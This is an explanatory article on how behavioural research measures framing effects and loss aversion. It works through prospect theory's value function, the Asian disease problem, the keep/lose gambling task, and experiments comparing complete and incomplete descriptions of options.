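# How framing effects and loss aversion are measured in people

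## What the two effects are and why they differ

A framing effect is a change in a person's choice or judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. A butcher can label the same mince 80% lean or 20% fat. A surgeon can report that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, or that 10 die. Each description is a frame. Loss aversion is a tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so that losing $100 feels worse than winning $100 feels good.

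Both ideas became famous largely through the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who built them into one theory of choice in the late 1970s and refined it into the 1990s. Because the ideas share this origin, people often cite the best-known framing experiment, a choice between two programs against a deadly disease, as evidence of loss aversion. Under the theory that Tversky and Kahneman used to explain it, the experiment is not evidence of loss aversion, as a few definitions and some simple arithmetic will show.

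### Value, utility and description

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with an 85% chance of $1,000 and a 15% chance of nothing has an expected value of $850. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, reported that a large majority would still rather have $800 for sure. That preference is risk averse. Someone who turns down a sure thing for a gamble with the same or a lower expected value is risk seeking.

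Expected utility theory values money by the satisfaction, or utility, it gives its owner. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that each additional dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. If so, $800 has more than 80% of the utility of $1,000, and a person can sensibly take $800 over an 80% chance of $1,000 although the two have the same expected value. The modern rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and pick the option with the largest total. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, a survey chapter for economists, point out that the rule allows utility curves of any shape, so it can fit people who like gambles as well as people who dislike them. They add that economists nearly always apply it to final wealth. For somebody who owns W, a $20 bet on a coin flip is then a choice between W and an even chance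 of W + $20 or W − $20.

Expected utility theory allows a person to prefer either the sure option or the gamble, but not to switch between them when only the description changes, because the final outcomes and their utilities stay the same. This requirement is called description invariance, and it covers only descriptions that the person, on reflection, would recognize as the same problem. For example, a patient who would choose surgery on hearing that 90 in 100 survive it should also choose it on hearing that 10 in 100 die. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) ranked the main assumptions behind expected utility by their appeal as standards of rational choice. Some of the other assumptions had already been given up to fit the evidence, but all theorists accepted invariance, and most had never stated it.

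The reference point is the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. It is often what the person has now, but it can also be what they expected to have. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) gives the example of an employee who expected a salary of $50,000 and gets $40,000. The employee will see this as a loss, even though the salary adds to what they already have.

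### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, offered their theory as a description of what people do, in place of expected utility. In prospect theory a person chooses in two steps: they first frame the problem, which includes settling on a reference point, and then they evaluate the options as framed. A widely used formula for the evaluation comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Write x for the change from the reference point. Its value is

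v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain,

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is a loss.

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula separately for each of 25 graduate students from Stanford and Berkeley. The median estimates were α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Such a small, narrow sample is weak evidence about people in general, but the estimates are useful for worked examples.

The formula bundles three claims together, and they need prising apart.

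Reference dependence is the claim that people value changes rather than totals, which is why x measures a distance from the reference point. Without it, wording could not affect the value assigned to an outcome, because descriptions in terms of lives saved and lives lost give the same final count. The economist Harry Markowitz had suggested something similar in 1952.

Diminishing sensitivity is the claim that a given change matters less the further it lies from the reference point. The exponents α and β produce this effect when they are below 1. With an exponent of 0.88, going from a gain of $100 to a gain of $200 adds about 48 units of value, while going from $1,100 to $1,200 adds about 38. Likewise, the second $100 lost hurts less than the first. This makes people risk averse among gains, because the extra prize in a gamble adds too little value to justify the risk, and risk seeking among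 losses, because the extra loss adds too little pain to justify paying to avoid the risk.

Loss aversion is the claim that the loss aversion coefficient, λ, is greater than 1. Under the 1992 median estimates, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 units and a loss of $100 has a value of about −129. According to O'Donoghue and Sprenger, loss aversion was the part of the theory Kahneman and Tversky were least confident about.

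Diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion are independent. With both exponents set to 1 and λ left at 2.25, the curve becomes two straight lines that meet in a kink at the reference point. Economists often use this version to model loss aversion by itself. With λ set to 1 and the exponents left at 0.88, the curve is a gentle S in which losses mirror gains.

Prospect theory also includes probability weighting. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and as if moderate and large ones were smaller, so the theory multiplies each outcome's value by a decision weight instead of the stated probability.

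### Six hundred lives

In the disease problem, an outbreak threatens to kill 600 people. One program leaves 200 of them alive and 400 dead for certain. The other offers a one-third chance that everybody lives and a two-thirds chance that everybody dies. Most people pick the certain program when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as lives lost.

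Kahneman and Tversky traced the switch to the reference point. Talk of saving lives invites readers to start from 600 deaths, which makes every survivor a gain. Talk of people dying invites them to start from no deaths at all, and then every death is a loss. Put those gains and losses into the value function, leave the probabilities unweighted, and the options come out like this:

| Frame | Sure option | Gamble | Gamble ÷ sure option |
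|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | 0.88 |
| Lives lost | −λ × 400^0.88 = −λ × 194.9 | −λ × ⅔ × 600^0.88 = −λ × 185.6 | 0.95 |

When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the gamble is worth about 0.88 times as much as the sure option, so a person should take the sure option. When they are described as lives lost, the gamble is about 0.95 times as bad as the sure loss, so the same person should reverse their preference and gamble.

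The loss-aversion coefficient λ multiplies both options in the loss frame, so it doesn't affect which one the person prefers. At λ = 2.25, the sure loss has a value of −438.5 and the gamble −417.7, so the person gambles. At λ = 1, which means no loss aversion, the values are −194.9 and −185.6, and the person still gambles. So would someone with λ = 0.5, who minds losses less than they enjoy gains.

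A gamble that offers x/p with probability p has the same expected value as a sure amount x. The ratio of the gamble's value to the sure amount's value is p^(1−α) for gains and p^(1−β) for losses, because everything else, including λ, cancels. For the two programs, this ratio is (1/3)^0.12 = 0.88 in the gain frame and (2/3)^0.12 = 0.95 in the loss frame. If α and β were 1, both ratios would be 1, and the person would be indifferent between the programs in either frame, however large their λ. A reversal between frames therefore tests diminishing sensitivity together with the shift of reference point, and is not evidence of loss aversion.

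In *The reflection effect*, a chapter of an online textbook, Collins shows that a person's choice can reverse between gains and losses under a square-root value function with no loss-aversion parameter λ. A sure gain of $10 has a value of 3.16 and an even chance of gaining $20 has a value of 2.24, so the person takes the sure $10. When the amounts are losses, the values are −3.16 and −2.24, so the person takes the bet.

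Probability weighting changes the numbers, but λ still cancels out. The weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 barely change a one-third chance of a gain, which becomes 0.34, but reduce a two-thirds chance of a loss to 0.56. The gamble on lives saved is still worth about 0.88 of the sure option, while the gamble on lives lost goes from 0.95 as bad as the sure loss to about 0.81. This may help explain why, in the original data, the majority for the gamble under lives lost was a little larger than the majority for the sure program under lives saved. The curve alone predicts the opposite. With some 150 people reading each version, though, the difference could easily be chance.

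The theory's inventors gave the same explanation. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which introduced the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the S-shape of the value function and the underweighting of moderate and high probabilities. They also mentioned the stronger response to losses, but they illustrated it with people's reluctance to bet on a fair coin and did not use it to explain the reversal. O'Donoghue and Sprenger say more directly that loss aversion is "irrelevant" for choices that lie wholly among gains or wholly among losses.

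### Risk seeking for losses is not loss aversion

In ordinary English, loss aversion is easy to confuse with risk seeking for losses. "People hate losing so much that they will gamble to avoid it" describes risk seeking for losses, though it sounds like a definition of loss aversion. Specialists also confuse the two. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) defines loss aversion as a tendency both to feel greater discomfort and to make riskier decisions when facing losses. In the next paragraph, it derives the preference reversal in the disease problem from the curvature of the value function, without using loss aversion.

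The two attitudes affect risk-taking in opposite ways. When both options are losses, diminishing sensitivity makes people more willing to gamble. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a large majority would rather face an 85% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $800 for sure, although the average loss from the gamble is $850. Loss aversion makes people less willing to take mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's samples, most undergraduates would risk $10 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $30.

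Suppose a mixed gamble wins or loses $10 on a coin toss, and give the two sides equal weight. Its value is ½ × 10^0.88 − ½ × λ × 10^0.88, which is negative if λ is above 1 and zero if λ equals 1. As long as α and β are equal, their size doesn't affect the sign, so the choice depends on λ. The disease problem is the reverse, because λ drops out and the choice depends on the curvature. Someone with strong diminishing sensitivity and no loss aversion would therefore show the framing effect but be indifferent to the coin toss, while someone with loss aversion and a value function that is straight on each side of zero would refuse the toss and show no framing effect.

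Ordinary expected utility can explain the refused bets without λ, but only if people would also make absurd choices about larger bets. O'Donoghue and Sprenger recount a proof by the economist Matthew Rabin: if a person who maximizes expected utility turns down an even chance to lose $100 or gain $110 at every level of wealth, that person must also turn down an even chance to lose $1,000 or gain any sum. The utility curve would have to bend so sharply over $100 that no large prize could be worth much. A kink at the reference point avoids this, since it makes people wary of small mixed gambles without bending the curve elsewhere. It is also closer to how people explain their choices. When the economist Paul Samuelson offered his lunch companions a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, one declined because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain".

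Evidence for loss aversion has to come from comparisons between a gain and a loss. The comparison need not involve a gamble. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended the idea to consumer choice, where the loss might be giving up something one owns. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman listed framing effects, risk seeking and loss aversion separately among the main facts that a theory of choice must explain.

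### When the coefficient does not cancel

Whether λ cancels depends on where the reference point lies. In the standard reading of the disease problem, the reference point is either everybody dead or nobody dead, so the outcomes are all gains or all losses. If it lies somewhere between the two, there can be both gains and losses, and λ no longer cancels.

Kőszegi and Rabin give an example in which the sums of money stay the same but the choice depends on what the person expected to pay. She faces a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can buy insurance against it for $55. If she expected to pay nothing, both options are losses, so λ applies to both and cancels. She declines the insurance because the premium exceeds the average loss of $50, and diminishing sensitivity further favors the gamble. If she expected to pay the $55, buying insurance is neither a gain nor a loss, and going without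 it is a mixed gamble, with an even chance of coming out $55 better off or $45 worse off. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the possible loss counts as $90 against a gain of $55, so she buys the insurance.

Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, propose that in choices between a sure thing and a gamble, the reference point is the sure thing. In the disease problem, the gamble then becomes a one-third chance of 400 more survivors and a two-thirds chance of 200 fewer. Loss aversion now counts against the gamble, but with a fixed λ it does so equally in both frames, so it does not explain the reversal. Mellers and Yin answer that the sure thing can itself feel good or bad, and that these feelings predict whether a person is loss averse or the opposite, gain seeking. If they are right, the disease problem does bear on loss aversion. But that conclusion depends on accepting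 their view of the reference point, and people's choices in the disease problem cannot show which reference point they used.

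## The disease problem and other risky choices framed as gains or losses

Tversky and Kahneman gave the disease problem to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia, who answered short questionnaires in class. All the students read that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and that there were two programs for fighting it. They had to treat each program's figures as exact scientific estimates. One group of 152 students chose between programs A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

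| Program | Outcome as worded | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | ⅓ chance that all 600 will be saved, ⅔ chance that none will | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | ⅓ chance that nobody will die, ⅔ chance that all 600 will | 78% |

A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. But 72% chose the sure program when it was worded as A and 22% chose it when it was worded as C, a difference of 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, without giving figures. The problem became the most popular framing task, according to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, and Kühberger notes that most later studies kept its 600 people and its one-third chance.

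### What each part is for

The two versions are equivalent because the disease is expected to kill 600 people. Without that total, readers couldn't work out from "200 people will be saved" how many would die, so no statement about deaths could be equivalent to it.

The total also has to stay the same in both versions. In Kahneman and Tversky's money problems, most people chose a sure gain of $800 over a gamble but gambled to avoid a sure loss of $800. Winning $800 and losing $800 are different outcomes, so this switch does not violate description invariance, although it resembles the disease result. Zhen and Yu (2016), in *All framing effects are not created equal*, call a switch between real gains and real losses a reflection effect and distinguish it from a framing effect, in which only the description changes.

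Their own experiment varied the story and the wording separately. In some stories, a disease or kidnappers threatened people's lives. In another, miners who had discovered gold would lose part of it. Each story had a positive and a negative wording. The negative wording raised the rate of gambling from 46% to 57% when lives were at stake and from 35% to 44% when gold was at stake. People gambled less over gold with either wording, so an experimenter who changed the story and the wording together could not have separated their effects.

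The sure option and the gamble have equal expected values, since a third of 600 is 200. Description invariance does not require this, because anyone who takes the sure program in one version should take it in the other, whatever the averages. But equal averages make the test more sensitive. If the gamble saved 500 people on average, nearly everybody might take it under either wording, and the wording could then change few choices.

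In the gambling task in *Self-referencing versus other-referencing in gambling*, a brain stimulation experiment, the sure option and the gamble usually have different average payoffs. A player with 50 cents at stake could secure 20 cents or gamble for the full 50, with a 20, 40, 60 or 80% risk of losing it all. The gamble is worth 40 cents on average at the lowest risk and 10 cents at the highest, and it matches the sure 20 cents only at 60%. At the other risk levels, a player has a good reason to prefer one option however the choice is framed.

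Certainty also affects these choices. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about another epidemic, most people thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. But most also preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100, although the second pair of options is the first with every probability divided by ten. Certainty seems to make bad outcomes look worse and good ones look better, which would add to the reversal in the disease problem. But certainty can't be essential to the reversal. In a 2022 experiment that Kühberger describes, DeKay and colleagues sometimes replaced the sure option with a slightly risky one. They also swapped human lives for money, animals or crops, multiplied the amounts, used 13 different probabilities, made the expected values unequal and reversed the order of the options. The framing effect persisted through nearly all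 of these changes.

The verb presents the outcome as good or bad. Ideally nothing else would change with it, but in the disease problem the number changes too, from 200 saved to 400 dead. Each description of the sure program also mentions only the people saved or only the people who die, while each description of the gamble gives both possible results. This omission has its own effect on choices, so the verb alone can't explain the 50-point difference.

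Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, found that the wording of the disease problem influenced students most when the programs had the uninformative labels "Program A" and "Program B", which gave them little else to go on. He asked students which political party they identified with and, about three weeks later, gave them a version of the problem. With the plain labels, 68% chose the sure program when outcomes were described as lives saved and 24% when they were described as lives lost, close to the original figures. When the sure program was named after the student's own party and the gamble after the opposing party, the figures were 74% and 59%. With the party names swapped, they were 29% and 18%. The gap between the frames therefore shrank from 44 points to 15 and 11, respectively. Each of the six groups had only 50 to 65 students, but drops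 of that size are hard to attribute to chance.

Even the introduction to the problem can affect the result. Druckman cites an experiment by Bless, Betsch and Franzen, who found the usual framing effect when they presented the task as medical research and no effect when they presented it as statistical research.

The original problem and most of its successors also make readers choose, without letting them say they are indifferent. Someone who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to prefer either program but must still pick one. Forcing a choice reveals slight preferences that an "indifferent" option would hide, but it also makes them look the same as strong ones. The 50-point difference could mean that the wording reversed strong preferences, or that it swayed people who barely had any.

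Finally, each person reads only one version, which should be chosen at random. Someone who has just answered the lives-saved version may recognize the lives-lost version as the same problem and repeat their answer to be consistent. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* cites evidence that showing people both frames can weaken the effect. But if each person sees only one frame, the two groups have to be alike in other ways. If a morning class read about lives saved and an afternoon class about lives lost, a difference between the classes could be mistaken for an effect of wording. Tversky and Kahneman wrote only that "a second group of respondents" received the lives-lost version. In later experiments, such as one by Mellers and Yin, researchers assigned people to a frame at random.

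Each participant saw only one version of the problem, so this design can't show whether anyone would have chosen differently under the other version. The data therefore can't support Kühberger's statement that about 75% of the original participants showed the effect and the other 25% did not. The 72% who chose A and the 78% who chose D were different people. If the two groups were alike, the share who would have chosen both A and D is between 50% and 72%. It can't be lower than 50%, because at most 28% would have chosen B and at most 22% would have chosen C, which together exclude at most 50%. It can't be higher than 72%, because only 72% chose A.

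### Keeping £20 or losing £30

Researchers need many choices from a person to measure how much that person responds to frames. In 2006, De Martino and colleagues designed a task that collected many choices from each person in a brain scanner. Each trial began with a message stating a starting sum, such as "You receive £50". The players knew they could not just keep it all. They then had four seconds to choose between a sure option and a gamble.

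The sure option was to "keep £20" of the £50 in the gain frame and to "lose £30" of it in the loss frame, so the player would have £20 either way. The gamble appeared as the same pie chart in both frames, with the chance of keeping the whole £50 in green and the chance of losing all of it in red. The gamble is worth £20 on average when the green slice covers 40% of the chart.

Twenty students and graduates saw the two frames in a mixed order. They gambled on 42.9% of trials when the sure option used the word "keep" and on 61.6% when it used "lose". All 20 gambled more often with "lose", some by a much wider margin than others. When the experimenters questioned them afterward, 16 seemed unaware of any bias. Participants took about 1.9 seconds to decide in either frame, so there is no sign that one wording was harder to process than the other.

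Asking for so many choices creates problems that a one-question survey doesn't have. A bored player who presses buttons at random will gamble equally often in both frames and look immune to framing. The task therefore includes catch trials, in which one option is plainly better, such as a 95% chance of keeping everything versus a guarantee of keeping half. Zhen and Yu dropped eight of their 159 volunteers for doing badly on these. Losing a gamble may also make a player take more or fewer risks on the next one, so the experimenters don't reveal how the gambles turned out. *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts*, an experiment involving autistic people, kept both precautions. It also matched the trials in pairs, so that each of its 16 "keep" trials had a "lose" trial with the same sums and probabilities.

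Prospect theory explains this result as it explains the disease problem, if the wording of the sure option also changes how the player sees the gamble. "Keep £20" sets the reference point at £0, so the gamble is a 40% chance of gaining £50. With the exponent of 0.88, the sure gain is worth 14.0 and the gamble 12.5, so the player keeps the £20. "Lose £30" sets the reference point at £50, so the gamble is a 60% chance of losing £50. The sure loss is worth −19.9λ and the gamble −18.8λ, so λ cancels again and the player gambles.

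Because the pie chart never changes, players may not reassess the gamble and might judge only the sure option differently. Then λ would no longer cancel, and a larger λ would make "lose £30" look worse compared with the chart. But the direction of the effect still would not be evidence of loss aversion, because even someone who minds losses very little would find a loss worse than a gain when comparing each with the same gamble.

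### Do the two tasks measure the same thing?

In the disease problem, each person makes one decision about the lives of imaginary strangers, so researchers can measure the framing effect only as a difference between groups. In the keep/lose task, each person makes dozens of decisions about modest sums for themselves, which lets researchers score each person by how much more often they gamble under "lose" than under "keep". Some of the money can be real. Zhen and Yu, for example, randomly picked one trial with a starting gain and one with a starting loss and paid their volunteers according to the results.

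The tasks also differ in which options are reworded. Tversky and Kahneman reworded both, so the reversal could come from the sure program, the gamble or both. De Martino and colleagues reworded only the sure option, which narrows down where the effect starts. According to Kühberger's review, Kühberger and Gradl had people evaluate the options one at a time instead of choosing between them. The frame changed how people evaluated the sure option but had little effect on how they evaluated the gamble. If that holds generally, rewording the gambles in the disease problem (programs B and D) has little effect, and this difference from the keep/lose task matters less than it seems.

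Zhen and Yu gave both kinds of task to the same people. On average, the effects were almost the same size. In the keep/lose task with a starting gain, the negative wording raised gambling from 44.9% to 55.5%, and in the stories about endangered lives it raised gambling by 11 points. But how strongly the wording swayed a person in one task barely predicted how strongly it swayed them in the other (the correlation was 0.056, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

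Zhen and Yu conclude that the two tasks may not measure the same trait, which matters for studies that use only one of the tasks to link framing to genes or personality. But noise could explain part of the result. Each person's score on the stories about endangered lives rested on eight choices in each frame, and a score based on so few choices will correlate weakly with any other measure. Even within one type of task, the scores for gains and for losses correlated at only 0.16 to 0.18. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust individual scores, but it can't show whether the tasks measure different traits or measure one trait badly.

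### Which frame moves people?

A difference in choices between two frames doesn't show which frame affected people. Describing outcomes as lives saved might make people more likely to choose the sure program, describing them as lives lost might make people more likely to choose the gamble, or both might happen. To find out, an experimenter needs to know what people would choose with no frame.

De Martino and colleagues found that players gambled on 42.9% of trials with the word "keep", reliably below 50%, and on 61.6% with the word "lose", reliably above it. The options had equal expected values, but players wouldn't necessarily split evenly between them without a frame, because expected utility theory allows people to like or dislike risk. If these players would have gambled on 43% of trials without any frame, "keep" had no effect and "lose" produced the whole difference.

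Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, proposed measuring the baseline instead of assuming it. He described the disease problem to some people in terms of survival, to some in terms of mortality, and to others in both terms, as a neutral control condition. In the control condition, the sure program read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Druckman argued that these answers show people's preferences before either frame has influenced them. The effect of each frame is then the difference between choices under that frame and choices in the control condition.

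Kühberger takes the result as preliminary evidence that an even split is the right baseline. If half the people in the 1981 study would have chosen the sure program without either frame, the lives-saved wording raised that share by 22 percentage points and the lives-lost wording lowered it by 28, so both frames had an effect and neither dominated. This is only a rough estimate, because the baseline comes from different people tested two decades later. An experiment that needs to separate the effects of the two frames should include its own control group. The keep/lose task could use one too, with the sure option worded as "keep £20 and lose £30".

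The sentence in the control condition contains both verbs and both numbers, and Kühberger points out that either the verbs or the numbers could neutralize the frame. The sentence "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" would give both numbers but only one of the verbs. Supplying the missing number may not be enough to neutralize the frame, since *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* reports a framing effect even among people who read both halves of every outcome.

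## Complete and incomplete descriptions of the options

In the standard disease problem, the gamble's description gives both possible results, but the sure option's description gives only the good part (200 saved) or only the bad part (400 dead). A complete description gives both parts, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Comparing complete and incomplete descriptions can show how much of the framing effect comes from the missing part and how much from the wording.

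### Deleting half of the gamble

If people's choices depend on which half of an option's description is missing, deleting half of the gamble's description should change their choices too. Kühberger and Tanner tested this in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from the United States and Germany. Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021). In one of the four scenarios, a disease threatens 12 species of fish in a lake. The sure option is described as 4 species surviving (gain frame) or 8 dying (loss frame). The full description of the gamble gives a one-third chance that all 12 survive and a two-thirds chance that none do.

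Some people read the full gamble. Others read only the half about "all": a one-third chance that all 12 species will survive or, in the loss frame, a two-thirds chance that all 12 will die. The rest read only the half about "none": a two-thirds chance that none will survive or, in the loss frame, a one-third chance that none will die. Across the four scenarios, they chose the gamble this often:

| Gamble as described | 2010, gain frame | 2010, loss frame | China, gain frame | China, loss frame |
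|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| "All" half only | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| "None" half only | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

The framing effect disappeared when the description of the gamble gave only the "all" outcome, but it grew to 55 percentage points in the original experiment and 46 in China when the description gave only the "none" outcome.

Prospect theory can't explain why the effect vanished. In that theory an outcome of zero has a value of zero, so a two-thirds chance of saving nothing adds nothing to the gamble's value. Deleting it should make no difference.

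Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Reyna and Brainerd, explains the framing effect by proposing that people take in the exact numbers but prefer to decide on the simplest gist that separates the options. The gist of "200 people will be saved" is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the gamble is that some will be saved or none will. The options then differ only in the possibility that nobody is saved, which counts against the gamble. In the loss frame, the gist of the sure option is that some people will die, and the gist of the gamble is that some will die or none will, so the possibility of no deaths counts in the gamble's favor.

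If the "none" half is missing, both options have the same gist, so there is no reason to prefer either. If the "all" half is missing, only the contrast between some and none remains, so the framing effect should grow. Both predictions held in both experiments. Reyna argues in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* that zero differs in kind from other amounts because it means that something is completely absent.

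Zhou and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the exact numbers mattered. In one, they set the gamble's chance of success at 25%, 47% or 72%. In the other, they made the average number of children the gamble would save 20% lower or 20% higher than the number the sure option would save. The pattern in the table held each time, and people gambled almost as often when the gamble was worse on average as when it was better. This is hard to explain if people weigh the amounts carefully, and it fits the idea that they decide on the gist.

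### Nine descriptions in each frame

In Kühberger and Tanner's comparisons, the two frames still differ in content as well as wording. People in one frame read only about the gamble's good outcome ("all 12 will survive"), while people in the other read only about its bad outcome ("all 12 will die").

*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) describes all the possible ways to present the two options. The descriptions of the sure option and the gamble can each give the good part of the outcome, the bad part or both. That makes nine pairs of descriptions in the gain frame and nine in the loss frame. An experimenter can compare any gain pair with any loss pair, so there are 81 possible tests of the framing effect. *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?* (Dou and DeKay, 2019) noted that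 a 2018 review of earlier research reported results for only 7 of them.

Nine of the 81 comparisons are matched, meaning both frames describe the same parts of the outcomes and differ only in wording. For example, the gain frame might use "200 people are saved" where the loss frame uses "200 people do not die". The other 72, including the standard disease problem, are mismatched.

DeKay then repeated the experiment with a larger and more representative sample, in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (2026). The sample of 1,697 American adults closely matched the census on gender, race, region and income, but had too few people without a college education. Each person saw one of the 18 pairs of descriptions, applied to four scenarios: 3,000 people at risk from an infectious disease, 24,000 acres of crops in a drought, a $15,000 investment,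 and 7,200 animals threatened by a wildfire. The table gives the percentage of choices for the gamble, first in the gain frame and then in the loss frame.

| | Sure option: good part | Sure option: both parts | Sure option: bad part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble: good part** | 37 → 52 | 44 → 64 | 62 → 82 |
| **Gamble: both parts** | 24 → 26 | 25 → 35 | 35 → 48 |
| **Gamble: bad part** | 11 → 21 | 18 → 28 | 21 → 30 |

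Each cell is a matched comparison. The standard problem's gain frame is on the left of the middle row, and its loss frame is on the right. People chose the gamble 23.8% of the time in that gain frame and 47.5% in that loss frame, a difference of 23.7 percentage points. When both options were described completely, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, a difference of 9.9 points.

Mismatched descriptions can make the framing effect much larger or reverse it. For example, with the original problem's 600 lives, the gain frame could offer "200 people are saved" or "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved", while the loss frame could offer "400 people die" or "a 1/3 chance that no people die". With descriptions of this kind, people chose the gamble 11.3% of the time in the gain frame and 82.3% of the time in the loss frame, a gap of 71 percentage points.

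In another version, the gain frame offers "400 people are not saved" or "a 1/3 chance that 600 people are saved", and the loss frame offers "200 people do not die" or "a 2/3 chance that 600 people die". People gambled 62.0% of the time in this gain frame and 20.7% in this loss frame, so the usual framing effect was reversed, with a gap of 41 percentage points. The sure outcome and the gamble are the same in all of these versions.

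Matched comparisons are better evidence about wording, because a mismatched comparison can show an effect in either direction. In all nine matched comparisons, people gambled more in the loss frame, by 2 to 20 points, and seven of the differences were statistically significant.

The table also suggests why the effect vanished in Kühberger and Tanner's "all" version. That version compares a gain frame with only good parts (37% gambled in DeKay's data) to a loss frame with only bad parts (30%). In either frame, people gambled more when they read only good parts than when they read only bad parts. The mismatch therefore raised gambling in the gain frame and lowered it in the loss frame, which hid the effect of the wording. When the descriptions match, gambling rises from 37% in the gain frame to 52% in the loss frame with good parts only, and from 21% to 30% with bad parts only.

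### Earlier studies with complete descriptions

Before this work, most researchers thought that complete descriptions removed the framing effect. Kühberger wrote in 2023 that completing the sure option makes the effect disappear, and DeKay cites eight papers that typically found no effect.

In most of those studies, fewer than 100 people read complete descriptions. DeKay calculated that even 120 people making four choices each would give only a 20% chance of detecting a small effect and a 74% chance of detecting a medium one. The effect he later found was between small and medium. A small study could easily have missed it, so the earlier null results are weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

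The 2024 finding also came from a small sample of 97 people. It was significant among the 59 whom DeKay and Dou recruited online but not among the 38 students. In the replication, 477 people read complete descriptions. After allowing for differences in how much people like to gamble, DeKay estimated that the odds of choosing the gamble were 1.84 times as high in the loss frame as in the gain frame, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 2.5. The effect was significant in three of the four scenarios, and it held whether the sure option or the gamble came first. In 2024 the sure option had always come first, which can enlarge framing effects.

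Besides sample size, other differences between the studies may have contributed to the conflict. Most of the earlier studies took place outside the United States, and some used quite different materials. Betsch and Kraus, for instance, showed people videos of balls rolling down tracks that might be blocked.

The remaining effect is also modest. With complete descriptions, participants still chose the sure option about two-thirds of the time in the loss frame, so the wording changed some people's choices without reversing the majority. Even in the standard loss frame, participants in this sample chose the gamble slightly less than half the time.

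### Scoring the good and bad parts

The explicated valence account, which Tombu and Mandel proposed in 2015, explains framing effects by how positive or negative each option's description is. "200 people will be saved" is positive, "400 people will die" is negative, and a gamble with both outcomes stated is mixed. People prefer positive to mixed and mixed to negative, so they choose the sure option in the standard gain frame and the gamble in the standard loss frame.

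DeKay and Dou turned this into a scoring rule. A description scores +1 if it gives only the good part, −1 if it gives only the bad part, and 0 if it gives both. The pull toward the gamble is its score minus the sure option's score:

pull = score of gamble − score of sure option

The predicted framing effect is the pull in the loss frame minus the pull in the gain frame, all divided by 2, which sets the standard effect at 1.

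| Comparison | Pull, gain frame | Pull, loss frame | Predicted effect | Observed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 1 | 24 points |
| Complete | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Amplified | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 2 | 71 points |
| Reversed | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 | −41 points |

The rule puts the four comparisons in the right order, but it predicts the second row poorly. Matched descriptions have the same scores in both frames, so the rule predicts no effect, yet people gambled more in the loss frame in all nine matched comparisons.

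DeKay fixed this in 2026 by changing one assumption. The original rule gives −1 to both "400 people will not be saved" and "no people will be saved", although the second outcome is plainly worse, as Kühberger and Tanner had already pointed out. DeKay therefore let negated phrases such as "not saved" and "not die" count for less than a full point and estimated how much less from people's choices. The sure option's scores for the good part, both parts and the bad part became +1, +0.39 and −0.23 in the gain frame, and +0.23, −0.39 and −1 in the loss frame. The gamble's scores stayed at +1, 0 and −1 because its descriptions contain no such phrases.

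A complete description of the sure option is positive on balance in the gain frame, because "200 people will be saved" counts in full and "400 people will not be saved" counts only a little. It is negative on balance in the loss frame for the same reason. With complete descriptions, the pull toward the gamble is 0 − 0.39 = −0.39 in the gain frame and 0 − (−0.39) = 0.39 in the loss frame, so the predicted framing effect is 0.39 times the standard one. The observed effect was 9.9 points, compared with 23.7 for the standard one, a ratio of 0.42.

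Fuzzy-trace theory is harder to apply to all 18 pairs, because doing so requires ranking "some people will not be saved" against "no people will be saved", and published statements of the theory don't settle which ranks higher. DeKay tried three versions. One ranks "none saved" higher, which follows from claims in the 2018 review but is hard to believe. Another treats the two as equal. The third ranks "some not saved" higher, which matches common sense, and it fitted best.

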